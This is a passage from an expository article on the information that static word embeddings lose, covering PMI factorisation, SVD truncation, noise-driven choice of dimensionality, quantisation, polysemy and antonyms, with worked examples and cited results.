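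Throwing away the context vectors loses more information, because the ideal products don't determine either set of vectors separately. Stretching every word vector to three times its length in some direction and shrinking every context vector to a third in the same direction leaves all the products the same but changes the distances between words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, note that the word vectors are therefore fixed only up to an arbitrary linear transformation of this kind, unless something about the training determines which one. Someone who has only the word vectors therefore can't read off the PMI of two words.

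### What a few hundred dimensions leave out

The largest loss comes from the limited length of the vectors. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table with about 36 billion cells. Word and context vectors of 1,000 numbers each contain about 379 million numbers, or roughly one for every 95 cells. *PMI Matrix Approximations with Applications to Neural Language Modeling* (2016) argues that a model finds useful vectors because it has to compress the table, and objects that the formula PMI − log k covers only the uninteresting case without compression.

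The table of all products is a matrix of rank at most d, the number of dimensions. The standard way to approximate a matrix with one of lower rank is truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes the original matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, and keeps only the d strongest. No other matrix of rank d approximates the original with a smaller total squared error.

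A small made-up table of association scores shows what this can do to a distinction:

| | sweat | ice | plate | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| cold | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| fork | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| spoon | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

This table is the sum of two patterns. The stronger one, with a singular value of 3, separates temperature words from tableware. Its cells are 0.75 where *hot* or *cold* meets *sweat* or *ice* and where *fork* or *spoon* meets *plate* or *table*, and −0.75 everywhere else. The weaker one, with a singular value of 1, adds 0.5 to *hot*–*sweat* and *cold*–*ice* and subtracts 0.5 from *hot*–*ice* and *cold*–*sweat*.

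The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of all the squared cells, here 9 + 1 = 10. Keeping only the stronger pattern retains 90% of that sum but gives *hot* and *cold* the same row, (0.75, 0.75, −0.75, −0.75). Scaling each dimension of the word vectors by the square root of its singular value gives one-dimensional vectors of 0.87 for both *hot* and *cold*, and −0.87 for both *fork* and *spoon*. Adding the second dimension separates *hot*, now (0.87, 0.71), from *cold*, now (0.87, −0.71).

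The rows for *fork* and *spoon* were already identical, so there was no difference between them to lose. The entire 10% loss came from the difference between *hot* and *cold*. A truncated SVD keeps the patterns that account for most of the numbers in the table, but translating a text or controlling a thermostat may depend on a distinction that accounts for very few of them. We therefore can't tell from the average error whether a particular distinction has survived.

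### Measurements on Wikipedia

Levy and Goldberg measured how far real vectors fall short of the ideal. They trained SGNS on English Wikipedia, about 1.5 billion words, and left out words that occurred fewer than 100 times. For comparison, they built a table of PMI − log k with every negative score set to zero. This matrix is sparse, meaning that most cells are zero and take up no memory, so a computer can store it without compressing it into short vectors. They also compressed the sparse matrix with truncated SVD. The next table gives the percentage by which each kind of vector missed the best possible value of the SGNS objective with k = 1:

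| Method | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS | 31.4% | 29.4% | 7.40% |
| Truncated SVD | 26.1% | 25.2% | 24.2% |

Up to 500 dimensions, SVD did slightly better than SGNS at SGNS's own objective. At 1,000 dimensions, SGNS went from 29.4% off the optimum to 7.40%, while SVD improved little. The extra dimensions alone probably don't explain this drop, because with k = 15 SGNS was already within 7.80% at 100 dimensions. SVD did much worse with k = 15, missing the optimum by about 266%. Subtracting a larger log k turns more cells into zeros. Levy and Goldberg suspect that SVD then produces a table close to all zeros, because it treats a zero that stands for "never seen" like any other number.

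Levy and Goldberg report that the sparse matrix falls short of the best possible objective value by less than 0.0001%. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, since replacing negative scores with zero should lower the objective. With k = 1, a pair that occurs once but is expected twice by chance does about 9% worse at a product of 0 than at its ideal value. They estimated the objective from a sample of 10 million pairs, which may have hidden the loss. The sparse matrix still keeps every above-chance association exactly, which no short vector does.

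The sparse matrix does not score best on every test, which suggests that losing co-occurrence information is not what limits word vectors. The table below gives the best result for each method over three values of k, with 1,000 dimensions for SVD and SGNS. The two similarity tests, WordSim353 and MEN, measure how closely the vectors' ranking of word pairs matches people's ranking, with 1 being perfect agreement. The syntactic analogies are questions such as "*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what?", and the mixed set adds questions about things like capital cities.

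| Test | Sparse matrix | Truncated SVD | SGNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| MEN | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.716 |
| Mixed analogies | 65.5% | 56.7% | 61.9% |
| Syntactic analogies | 46.6% | 44.8% | 62.7% |

The sparse matrix scores higher than SGNS on three of the four tests, but its lead on the similarity tests is so small that Levy and Goldberg call the methods about equal there. On the fourth test, syntactic analogies, it scores 16 points lower than SGNS. That test has 7,118 questions, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

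Levy and Goldberg conjecture that weighting explains this, because syntactic questions depend on very common neighbours such as *the*, *many*, *will* and *had*. SGNS gives frequent pairs more weight, while SVD treats all cells alike. Another likely reason, which fits a remark in one of their footnotes, is that the sparse matrix loses some grammatical information. Verbs almost never follow *the* or *a*, and past-tense verbs rarely follow *be*, but the sparse matrix turns all these strongly negative associations into zeros. This discards little that matters for judging whether two words are similar, but it may discard much of the evidence about what kind of word each one is.

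### Which directions survive

Levy and Goldberg's result left a gap. It gives the ideal table, and it shows that SGNS settles for something of lower rank, but it doesn't say which low-rank table that is. In the general case, finding the best one is a hard computational problem, because each cell has its own weight. Karkada and colleagues got an answer in 2025 by changing the problem slightly. They replaced the SGNS objective with a simpler formula that is nearly the same when the products are small, gave every word a single vector for both roles, and chose the weights so that all pairs counted equally. Training then amounts to finding vectors whose products come as close as possible, in squared error, to the matrix

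M(i, j) = 2 · (r − 1)/(r + 1)

where r is the number of times words i and j occur together divided by the number that chance predicts. The solution is to keep the d strongest directions of M, its eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues (the counterpart of singular values for a matrix like this one).

For pairs near chance level, M is almost the same as PMI. When r = 2, for example, M is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. But M stays between −2 and 2. A pair that never occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity. Pairs that are 20 and 200 times as common as chance get 1.81 and 1.98 instead of 3.00 and 5.30. So the vectors in this model keep little of the difference between a strong association and a very strong one.

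The simplified model closely resembles word2vec. Karkada and colleagues trained both on 2 billion words of Wikipedia with 200 dimensions. Word2vec solved 68.0% of the mixed analogies, the simplified model solved 65.1%, and directly computing the strongest directions of M gave 66.3%. Using the strongest directions of positive PMI instead gave 50.6%, and using those of plain PMI gave only 8.4%. With plain PMI, the huge negative scores of pairs that hardly ever occur take up most of the available dimensions.

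These results cast doubt on the idea that SGNS beats SVD because it gives frequent pairs more weight. The direct computation weights every cell equally and nearly matches word2vec, so the earlier SVD vectors may have done worse because of the numbers in the table, not the lack of weights. But the experiments aren't strictly comparable, because Karkada and colleagues used only the 10,000 most common words. Weights should matter more in a vocabulary of 189,533 words, most of them rare.

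Their theory also gives the order in which the directions appear during training. From a small random start, a direction with eigenvalue λ stays near zero for a while and then grows quickly to its final size at around the time

τ = (1/λ) · ln(λ/s²)

where s² is its size at the start. With eigenvalues of 3 and 1, like the singular values in the *hot* and *cold* table, and a starting size of 0.01, the times are about 1.9 and 4.6. In a model that stopped training at time 3, *hot* and *cold* would differ from *fork* and *spoon* but hardly at all from each other. Stopping early has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. In real word2vec the steps overlap somewhat, but the general order holds.

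For Wikipedia text, the strongest directions correspond to broad topics. The words closest to the first are names such as *Jones*, *Scott* and *Gary*, which mark biographies. The second direction is about government (*council*, *national*, *republic*), the third about geography (*located*, *adjacent*, *north*) and the eleventh about war. By the hundredth, the nearest words, which include *il*, *northern*, *worker* and *oak*, have no clear topic in common. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) relies on this theory to compute its word vectors from the strongest directions, without any training.

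The topics reflect what Wikipedia has many articles about, so a different corpus would presumably rank them differently. The theory also doesn't cover everything about word2vec. Its model has one vector per word, so it can never represent directions with negative eigenvalues, which make up about half of M. Word2vec can represent them because it has separate context vectors. But in the setting that Karkada and colleagues analysed in 2026, the word vectors alone preserve only the size of each eigenvalue and not its sign. They therefore don't distinguish a direction along which similar words tend to appear together from one along which similar words tend not to.

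### Why broad distinctions come first

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why so few directions can hold so much information. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine, and each attribute independently raises or lowers the chance that two words occur together. The ratio r for two words is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm, the PMI, is a sum with one term per attribute. The PMI matrix therefore has at most one direction per attribute, plus one more. With 8 attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the matrix, but 9 directions reproduce every cell exactly.

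Without the logarithm, combinations of attributes take up directions of their own. In Wikipedia, too, Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies worked better with the logarithm of r than with r itself. In the model, the more strongly an attribute affects which words occur together, the larger its eigenvalue. A short vector therefore loses the weakest attributes first, however much they matter to the meaning. It also drops some noise, because when Korchinski and colleagues added random noise to the table, the noise produced its own directions, most of them weaker than the attributes. Real words are more complicated than the model, since one spelling can have several meanings and some attributes apply only to certain kinds of words.

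For words that form a hierarchy, the strongest directions tend to separate the largest groups. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found that words occur together less the further apart they are in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and that each additional dimension adds a finer pattern. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derived a similar order for models that predict the next word. In a small artificial data set about living things, the strongest direction separated animals from plants, and the next one separated mammals from other animals. The matrix in their theory records only whether a word ever follows a given context, not how often. The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as words, so the model learns the finer distinctions later but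 has enough dimensions to represent them.

Words for points in time show the same progression from coarse to fine. Karkada and colleagues (in the 2026 work with Korchinski) found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. If x is a month's position, running from −1 to 1 over the year, the theory gives the month a series of paired coordinates, up to a constant factor:

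aₙ cos(πnx) and aₙ sin(πnx), with aₙ = √(2s / (1 + s²π²n²))

Here n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and s measures how slowly the association fades with distance. The pairs of coordinates are ordered from largest to smallest. The first pair places the months on a circle. Later pairs go round two, three or more times a year and help to separate neighbouring months. For s = 1, the second pair is about half the size of the first. Years work similarly, but they form an open curve. A vector with few dimensions can therefore place a year in roughly the right part of the century without distinguishing it well from the year before.

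Karkada and colleagues then erased the table's information about months occurring with other months by setting those cells to chance level. With 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, though the analysis left out *May* because it is also a verb. The information remained in the rows for other words, because *ski* occurs more with *December* and *beach* more with *August*. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not.

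Word2vec is therefore more likely to lose a distinction that affects only a few words, even if they are common, than one that affects many. If the *hot* and *cold* table had ten words with the same row as *hot* and ten with the same row as *cold*, the singular value of the pattern that separates the two groups would rise from 1 to about 3.2. In a large vocabulary, that pattern could then rank above many that only a handful of words share.

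## How many dimensions are enough?

A few hundred dimensions are enough for most uses of static embeddings, and more can make the vectors worse. Co-occurrence counts come from a limited amount of text, so they reflect chance as well as how people use words. Dropping the weakest directions of the co-occurrence table removes some information about usage, but up to a point it removes more random variation.

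### A peak at 300 dimensions

In 1997, Landauer and Dumais measured how the number of dimensions affects scores on a synonym test. They applied latent semantic analysis to 4.6 million words of text from an encyclopedia for young students. They used truncated SVD to compress a table with a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each of 30,473 articles. The synonym test consisted of 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. For each question, the program picked whichever of the four options had the vector closest in direction to the question word's vector.

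With about 300 dimensions it got 64.4% right, almost exactly the average of applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries (64.5%). Since guessing would give 25%, Landauer and Dumais also corrected the scores for guessing, by subtracting 25 points and dividing by 0.75:

| Dimensions | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 13% |
| Around 300 | 45–53% |
| 30,473 (no compression) | 16% |

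Using the full table gave about 22 fewer correct answers out of 80 than using the short vectors, even though compression can't add information. The short vectors contained less information, but in a form much more usable to a program that only compares directions. The exact position of the peak is less certain, because scores dipped at 200 dimensions for no known reason and limited computing power ruled out tests between 1,050 dimensions and the full table.

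Landauer and Dumais explain the gain with a story about three houses. Jack looks down from a hill and estimates that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. Jill can draw a flat map that fits all three numbers. Then Jack mentions that the houses stand on a straight road. The estimates must contain errors, because 5 and 5 don't add up to 8, so Jill improves them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. If the road were curved, the same correction would make the map worse.

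Writers tend to use only one of *overweight* and *corpulent* in a given passage, so their rows in the raw word-by-passage table hardly overlap. Fitting every word into 300 dimensions can still place the words close together, because they occur with many of the same other words.

### Signal and noise

Yin and Shen (2018) explain the peak mathematically in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* by comparing two embeddings. The oracle embedding E comes from a perfect table of associations, which would take an infinitely long text to produce. The trained embedding Ê comes from a real table, which equals the perfect one plus noise. The best number of dimensions is the one that brings Ê closest to E.

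Most of the noise comes from the limited length of the text, though Yin (2018), in *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings*, notes that the random steps of training also contribute. If occurrences are independent, chance typically changes a count of n by about √n, and so changes its logarithm by about 1/√n. The change in the logarithm is about 0.05 for a pair that occurs 400 times and 0.5 for one that occurs 4 times.

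Subtracting one embedding from the other would be a poor way to compare them. Rotating all the vectors together changes every number but leaves the dot products between words the same. Yin trained word2vec on single characters twice with identical settings, and the second set of vectors was roughly a rotated copy of the first. Yin and Shen therefore compare dot products. Their pairwise inner product (PIP) loss is

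‖EEᵀ − ÊÊᵀ‖ = √( sum over all pairs of words i, j of (**e**ᵢ·**e**ⱼ − **ê**ᵢ·**ê**ⱼ)² )

where **e**ᵢ and **ê**ᵢ are the vectors of word i in the two embeddings.

The loss has a simple form if both embeddings give all their directions equal weight. Suppose that E has d dimensions and Ê has k, with k no larger than d. Then

‖EEᵀ − ÊÊᵀ‖² = d − k + 2‖ÊᵀE⊥‖²

The first part, d − k, measures lost signal, because each true direction that Ê has no room for adds 1. The second part measures noise, which is how far Ê extends into E⊥. E⊥ is all the directions at right angles to those of E, where a perfect table would have nothing.

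Suppose the perfect table has 10 directions and the trained embedding has 6 of them, all free of noise. The squared loss is 10 − 6 = 4. A seventh dimension reduces the lost signal to 3 but adds 2f of noise, where f is the share of its squared length that lies in E⊥. The total falls to 3.2 if f is 0.1, but rises to 4.6 if f is 0.8. An extra dimension therefore helps only when f is below one half, that is, when it holds more signal than noise.

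Weak directions are noisier because the same amount of noise disturbs them more. In Yin and Shen's formula, the expected noise in a direction grows with σ²/λ², where σ is the typical size of the noise in one cell and λ is the direction's singular value, so halving λ quadruples the expected noise. In a table with n rows and n columns, independent noise alone produces singular values of up to about 2σ√n. With 10,000 words and σ = 0.5, that comes to 100. A pattern that covers the whole table reaches a singular value of 100 if it shifts each cell by 0.01, while a pattern confined to 100 words and 100 contexts has to shift each of its cells by 1.

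A distinction that affects few words may be heavily mixed with noise even in a vector with enough dimensions to represent it.

### Predictions for word2vec and GloVe

To predict the best number of dimensions for a real corpus, Yin and Shen first estimate how noisy its table is. They split the text into two halves and build a table from each. The true associations are the same in both halves, so any difference between the tables is noise. They then simulate many tables with the same signal and noise, and pick the number of dimensions with the lowest average PIP loss.

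They tried this on Text8, a sample of about 17 million words from Wikipedia. The table below compares the dimensions they predicted with those that scored best on two tests of word relatedness, WordSim353 and MTurk771, and on a set of analogies. The "near-best range" covers dimensions whose extra PIP loss is at most 10% of the extra loss of a one-dimensional embedding.

| Method | Predicted best | Near-best range | WordSim353 | MTurk771 | Analogies |
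|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 129 | 48–269 | 56 | 102 | 220 |
| GloVe | 719 | 160–1,663 | 220 | 860 | 560 |

The theory predicts that GloVe needs more dimensions than skip-gram, and this holds on all three tests. But it predicts the best number of dimensions only roughly. For skip-gram on WordSim353, the best number is less than half the predicted one, and the near-best ranges are so wide that even a rough prediction would probably fall within them.

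Choosing too many dimensions also does little harm. Even with 10,000 dimensions, skip-gram kept 80% to 90% of its best score. Yin and Shen attribute this to skip-gram and GloVe in effect scaling each direction by the square root of its strength, so that weak and noisy directions contribute little to the dot products. They tested this with SVD vectors, whose scaling they could set by hand, and found that extra dimensions did more harm when the scaling made weak directions as long as strong ones.

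Text8 is very small. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia corpus was almost 90 times as large, and more text means less noise, so by Yin and Shen's theory the larger corpus should support more dimensions. The theory also assumes that the noise is independent and equally large in every cell. Neither assumption holds for real counts, because a single sentence changes many cells at once and rare pairs are much noisier than common ones. All three tests also compare the vectors directly, whereas a network trained for a task can learn to ignore a noisy direction or amplify a weak one, so it may need a different number of dimensions.

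### Dimensions in real tasks

Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, used a corpus about 600 times as large as Text8. They trained skip-gram vectors on 10 billion words, with several definitions of what counts as a word's context. Scores on word-similarity tests rose with the number of dimensions and levelled off at around 300. Scores on practical tasks followed no common pattern. These are the averages over the different kinds of context (Melamud and colleagues did not run the last two tasks at 600 dimensions):

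| Task | 50 dimensions | 200 dimensions | 600 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 74.7 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 88.4 | 88.6 | – |
| Finding names in text | 93.1 | 92.4 | – |

The differences probably depend on what else each system has to work with. The sentiment classifier's only input is the average of a sentence's word vectors, so it has no other source for information the vectors lack. The parser also gets parts of speech, and it can adjust the word vectors during training. The name finder already had a long list of other features, and extra dimensions made it slightly worse. A small number of dimensions can still be very useful. When Melamud and colleagues tested the name finder on a different collection of text from its training data, 25-dimensional vectors raised its F1 from 71.8 to between 77.4 and 79.8.

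Sometimes extra dimensions help only if they hold new information. Joining two 100-dimensional vectors trained on different kinds of context gave an average parsing score of 88.9, compared with 88.6 for single 200-dimensional vectors. Name finding improved from 92.4 to 92.8. The gains are small, but they suggest that the original vectors had room for most of what one kind of count could offer these tasks. Compressing the joined vectors with SVD made them worse than a single vector on every practical task.

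### Fewer numbers or fewer bits

An embedding takes up less space if it uses fewer numbers or stores each number less precisely. The second method, called quantisation, does surprisingly little harm. In *The Expressive Power of Word Embeddings*, Chen, Perozzi and colleagues (2013) reduced each number in several early embeddings to a single bit, its sign, then trained classifiers to distinguish, for example, singular from plural and positive from negative. Scores fell by no more than 7%, whereas cutting the number of dimensions lowered them significantly for every embedding. Even 50 signs allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

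May, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings*, found the same in a harder task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages. They compressed GloVe vectors of 300 numbers from 32 bits per number to 1 and trained a question-answering network on them. Its F1 fell by only 0.47 points. A network using GloVe vectors of 50 full-precision numbers scored more than 2.5 points lower than the one with 1-bit vectors, although its vectors took up 1,600 bits per word instead of 300. Rounding errors in different numbers are partly independent, so they tend to cancel when a network adds up hundreds of them, whereas deleting a direction removes its information from every word's vector.

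The PIP loss does not reflect this difference. The 1-bit vectors had a PIP loss more than 1.3 times as high as that of the 50-number vectors, and yet they worked better. May and colleagues propose another measure, the eigenspace overlap score:

𝓔 = ‖UᵀŨ‖² / max(d, k)

Here U holds the d directions of the original embedding table, all scaled to the same length, and Ũ holds the k directions of the compressed one. The score is 1 if the two tables span the same space and 0 if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. Keeping only the 50 strongest of 300 directions gives a score of 50/300, or about 0.17, even if those 50 account for nearly all the variation in the table.

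The overlap score is closely related to Yin and Shen's formula. When all directions have equal weight, the squared PIP loss is d + k − 2·max(d, k)·𝓔, so a higher overlap means a lower loss. The overlap score always weights directions equally, while the ordinary PIP loss gives strong directions more weight. Equal weights make sense if a trained model takes the embeddings as input, because the model can multiply a weak direction by a large number.

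The overlap score predicted task performance much better than the PIP loss did. Across six combinations of task and embedding, its rank correlation with performance was between 0.73 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.49 for the PIP loss. When May and colleagues used the scores to choose the better of two compressed embeddings, they chose wrongly 10% to 20% of the time with the overlap score and 31% to 40% with the PIP loss. These results cast doubt on using the PIP loss to choose a dimension for a practical task. They don't refute Yin and Shen's account of noise, because May and colleagues measured distance from the uncompressed vectors, not from ideal vectors without noise.

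May and colleagues also proved that, for linear regression, a higher overlap means a smaller average error over many random tasks. The error on a particular task can still be large despite a high overlap if the task depends entirely on one discarded direction, like the one that separates *hot* from *cold*. Another of their theorems guarantees a high overlap after rounding, but only if enough bits remain. It gives no guarantee at 1 or 2 bits per number, so it can't explain why 1-bit vectors succeed in experiments.

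Rounding may do more harm while a model is learning. In *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the training of language models with about 4 bits per number. They prove, under simplified assumptions, that rounding adds a floor of noise that swamps the weakest directions, and they report that this damaged the representations in GPT-2 and TinyLlama. May and colleagues rounded vectors once, after training, whereas rounding during training also affects the updates the model learns from, so a weak distinction may never form.

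### The width of current language models

The embeddings in large language models are much wider than 300 numbers. Those of Llama 3.1 405B have 16,384. Designers usually choose this width to suit the model's layers rather than the tokens. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so the input vector normally has to be as wide as the layers above it. But the two widths can differ. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, stores 128 numbers per token and expands them to 768, as *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) notes.

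Word embeddings seem to use far fewer dimensions than they have. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) examined the singular values of GPT-2's embedding table, which has 768 dimensions. About 10 to 30 directions stand out, and the rest resemble what random noise would produce. Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, measured how quickly the number of neighbours around a vector grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a flat surface, and each further dimension doubles that factor. By this measure, 300-dimensional word2vec and GloVe vectors have an intrinsic dimension of about 25. In Pythia, a family of language models, the figure was 25 out of 1,024 for a model with 410 million parameters and 122 out of 5,120 for one with 12 billion.

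Embeddings may need more than 25 numbers per word despite these figures. The method underestimates high dimensions. It gave 130 for random vectors that varied in all 300. Intrinsic dimension also ignores curvature. The closed curve that Karkada and colleagues derived for the months has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but even a circle needs two coordinates.

Bochkov's fixed token codes are a more direct test because they vary in only 16 independent directions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the best fixed-code model scored 64.39%, compared with 66.04% for the model with a learned table of 2,048 numbers per token. On WinoGrande, which tests understanding of ambiguous references, the scores were 57.46% and 58.56%. Bochkov points out that the limit of 16 directions applies only to linear operations on the codes. The network's later, nonlinear steps can combine the 16 digits into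 many more features. A narrow input therefore limits a deep network much less than a classifier that works directly on the vectors.

Weak directions can also matter more than their size suggests. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the output matrix, which turns a model's final vector into a score for each token. In ten language models, Xu erased what distinguished one text from another along the weakest 5% of the matrix's directions. This changed the predictions several times as much, on average, as random changes of the same length. After *She poured the milk into the*, for instance, both *cup* and *glass* are likely, and a small difference between their scores determines which is more likely. The weakest directions hold a large share of such differences. Removing them, as truncated SVD does, therefore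 hurt the models more than removing random directions. Choosing which directions to remove by their effect on predictions mostly avoided the problem. Xu didn't retrain the models after the cuts or test their input tables, but the result is a reason not to treat every weak direction as noise.

Some evidence also suggests that more width keeps helping. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For random directions, the average squared overlap is 1 divided by the width, so doubling the width halves the interference between features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that prediction error falls in the same proportion. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), real language models come close, with error inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91. This match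 doesn't prove that interference is the cause, because wider models also have larger layers, which could improve them for other reasons.

ByteDance's *Virtual Width Networks* (2025) widens the token vectors but keeps the main computations inside each layer at their original size. With vectors eight times as wide, a language model needed 2.5 times fewer training tokens to reach the same error. But the wider vectors run through the whole network, not just the input table, and the design allows a model to start from ordinary embeddings and widen them with a single matrix, which adds no independent directions. The gain may therefore come from extra room to store intermediate results rather than from a fuller description of each token.

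## Which distinctions do the vectors blur?

Static word vectors blur rare senses of words, opposites, category relations such as *dog* and *animal*, many facts about how things look, and the exact sizes of numbers. But they often contain more about these distinctions than they seem to. People usually compare word vectors by cosine similarity, which reduces hundreds of numbers per word to one score for each pair:

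cos(**u**, **v**) = **u**·**v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

Here ‖**u**‖ is the length of **u**. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When the cosine doesn't reflect a distinction, the training text may not have contained it, the training method may have discarded it, or the vectors may have had too few dimensions to encode it. The vectors may also encode the distinction in a direction that hardly affects the cosine.

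### Several senses in one vector

*Tie* can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but word2vec gives it a single vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that this vector is roughly a weighted average of the vectors that the senses would have had as separate words:

**v**(tie) ≈ α₁**v**(tie₁) + α₂**v**(tie₂) + α₃**v**(tie₃), with αᵢ = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

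where fᵢ is the number of times sense i occurs. In their model of text, one takes the average of the vectors around each occurrence of a word, averages again over all occurrences, and applies a linear transformation that is the same for every word. The result is the word's own vector. If 70% of the occurrences of *tie* are about clothes, clothing contexts make up 70% of the average, and a linear transformation keeps those proportions.

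To test the formula, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words, as if every *banana* and every *door* in Wikipedia became *banana-door*. They then compared the trained GloVe vectors of these words with the vectors the formula predicted. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

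Recovering the senses of a real word is harder, because one vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, which looks for a small set of directions that can rebuild every word vector from just a few of them. They chose 2,000 directions **A**ⱼ, which they call atoms, and allowed each word at most five. The method minimises the total squared error

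sum over all words w of ‖**v**(w) − sum over j of α(w, j)·**A**ⱼ‖²

The whole vocabulary shares 2,000 atoms, so words with related senses use the same ones. Of the five atoms for *tie*, one lies near *trousers*, *blouse* and *waistcoat*, two lie near words about sport, and one lies near *cables* and *wiring*. The fifth lies near *soprano* and *baritone* and is probably a mistake.

Arora and colleagues then tested the program on 200 ambiguous words. For each word, it picked four of 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words. About 65% of its picks were right, and it found 75% of the true senses, roughly as well as graduate students who weren't native English speakers. The program worked from the vectors alone, without going back to the source text, so a single vector can hold several senses.

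Cosine similarity can fail to distinguish a word's rare sense from a meaning the word never has. Suppose a word's vector is the frequency-weighted average of two sense vectors that are equally long and at right angles, and one sense accounts for 5% of the word's occurrences. The cosine between the word's vector and the rare sense is then 0.05/√(0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.053. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.058 in size.

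Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, measured this loss using Wikipedia's links, which show whether a particular *apple* is the fruit or the company. They sorted the linked nouns into 34 broad classes, such as food and organization, and trained classifiers to predict all of a word's classes from its vector. For comparison, they trained a separate vector for each sense and added these up, weighting them equally or by frequency. The table gives F1 scores for 400-dimensional vectors from a version of skip-gram that accounts for word order. Random guessing would score 0.273.

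| Vector | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word vector | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.790 |
| Senses weighted by frequency | 0.712 | 0.717 | 0.763 |
| Senses weighted equally | 0.747 | 0.814 | 0.844 |

All three kinds of vector have 400 dimensions, so the number of dimensions can't explain the differences between them. The ordinary vectors do worse than the equally weighted ones because training gives common senses more weight. They did much worse on senses that made up less than 30% of a word's occurrences. More training text reduces the noise in a vector but doesn't change these weights, since a sense that makes up 5% of a word's occurrences in a million words of text will probably make up about 5% in a billion.

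In practical tasks the ranking was reversed. One task was to name the type of thing that a phrase refers to in its sentence. Frequency-weighted vectors scored 65.4, ordinary ones 64.6 and equally weighted ones 61.6. With equal weights, the system labelled *Friday* a location in a sentence about an announcement, because the word can also refer to Friday Mountain. Tests on sentiment and similar tasks gave similar results. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that these tasks rarely need rare senses, so the tasks can't measure how much losing those senses would harm performance.

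### Opposites

Opposites such as *hot* and *cold* end up with similar vectors, but a small calculation shows how two vectors can have a high cosine and still differ in a useful way. Suppose *large* and *small* share a component **c**, which comes from the many contexts that suit both words, and differ by a component **s** at right angles to it:

**large** = **c** + **s** and **small** = **c** − **s**

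If two words have the vectors **c** + **s** and **c** − **s**, they share **c** and differ in the sign of **s**. When **c** and **s** are orthogonal, with lengths 3 and 1, the cosine between the word vectors is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, so the words look like near-synonyms. Subtracting the second vector from the first removes **c** and leaves 2**s**.

For years, the standard tests of word vectors barely measured this problem. The instructions for WordSim353 told raters to treat opposites as similar. Raters also scored *coffee* and *cup* higher than *car* and *train*, although coffee and cups have little in common beyond being used together. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) therefore created *SimLex-999*, for which 500 native English speakers rated 999 pairs for similarity alone, so that associated but different things, such as *movie* and *theater*, would score low.

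Compared with human raters, word vectors did much worse on SimLex-999 than on WordSim353. On WordSim353, the best model's correlation with the ratings was 0.71, higher than the average correlation between two raters (0.61). *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) reports that raters agreed at 0.67 on SimLex-999. Every model that Hill and colleagues tested scored well below that. Most of the difficulty came from pairs that are strongly associated but not similar.

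Part of the loss comes from the training method. Hill and colleagues found that vectors trained on grammatical links between words distinguished similarity from association better than vectors trained on neighbours in running text. Narrowing the window of neighbours made no clear difference, though some researchers had expected it to help.

Another remedy is to correct the vectors with a thesaurus after ordinary training. The program moves listed synonyms closer together and listed opposites further apart, while trying to leave each word's other neighbours where they were. A better similarity score afterwards doesn't prove that the original vectors lacked the distinction, because the correction not only adds knowledge from the thesaurus but also enlarges existing differences such as **s** enough to noticeably affect the cosine.

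### Which word is the category?

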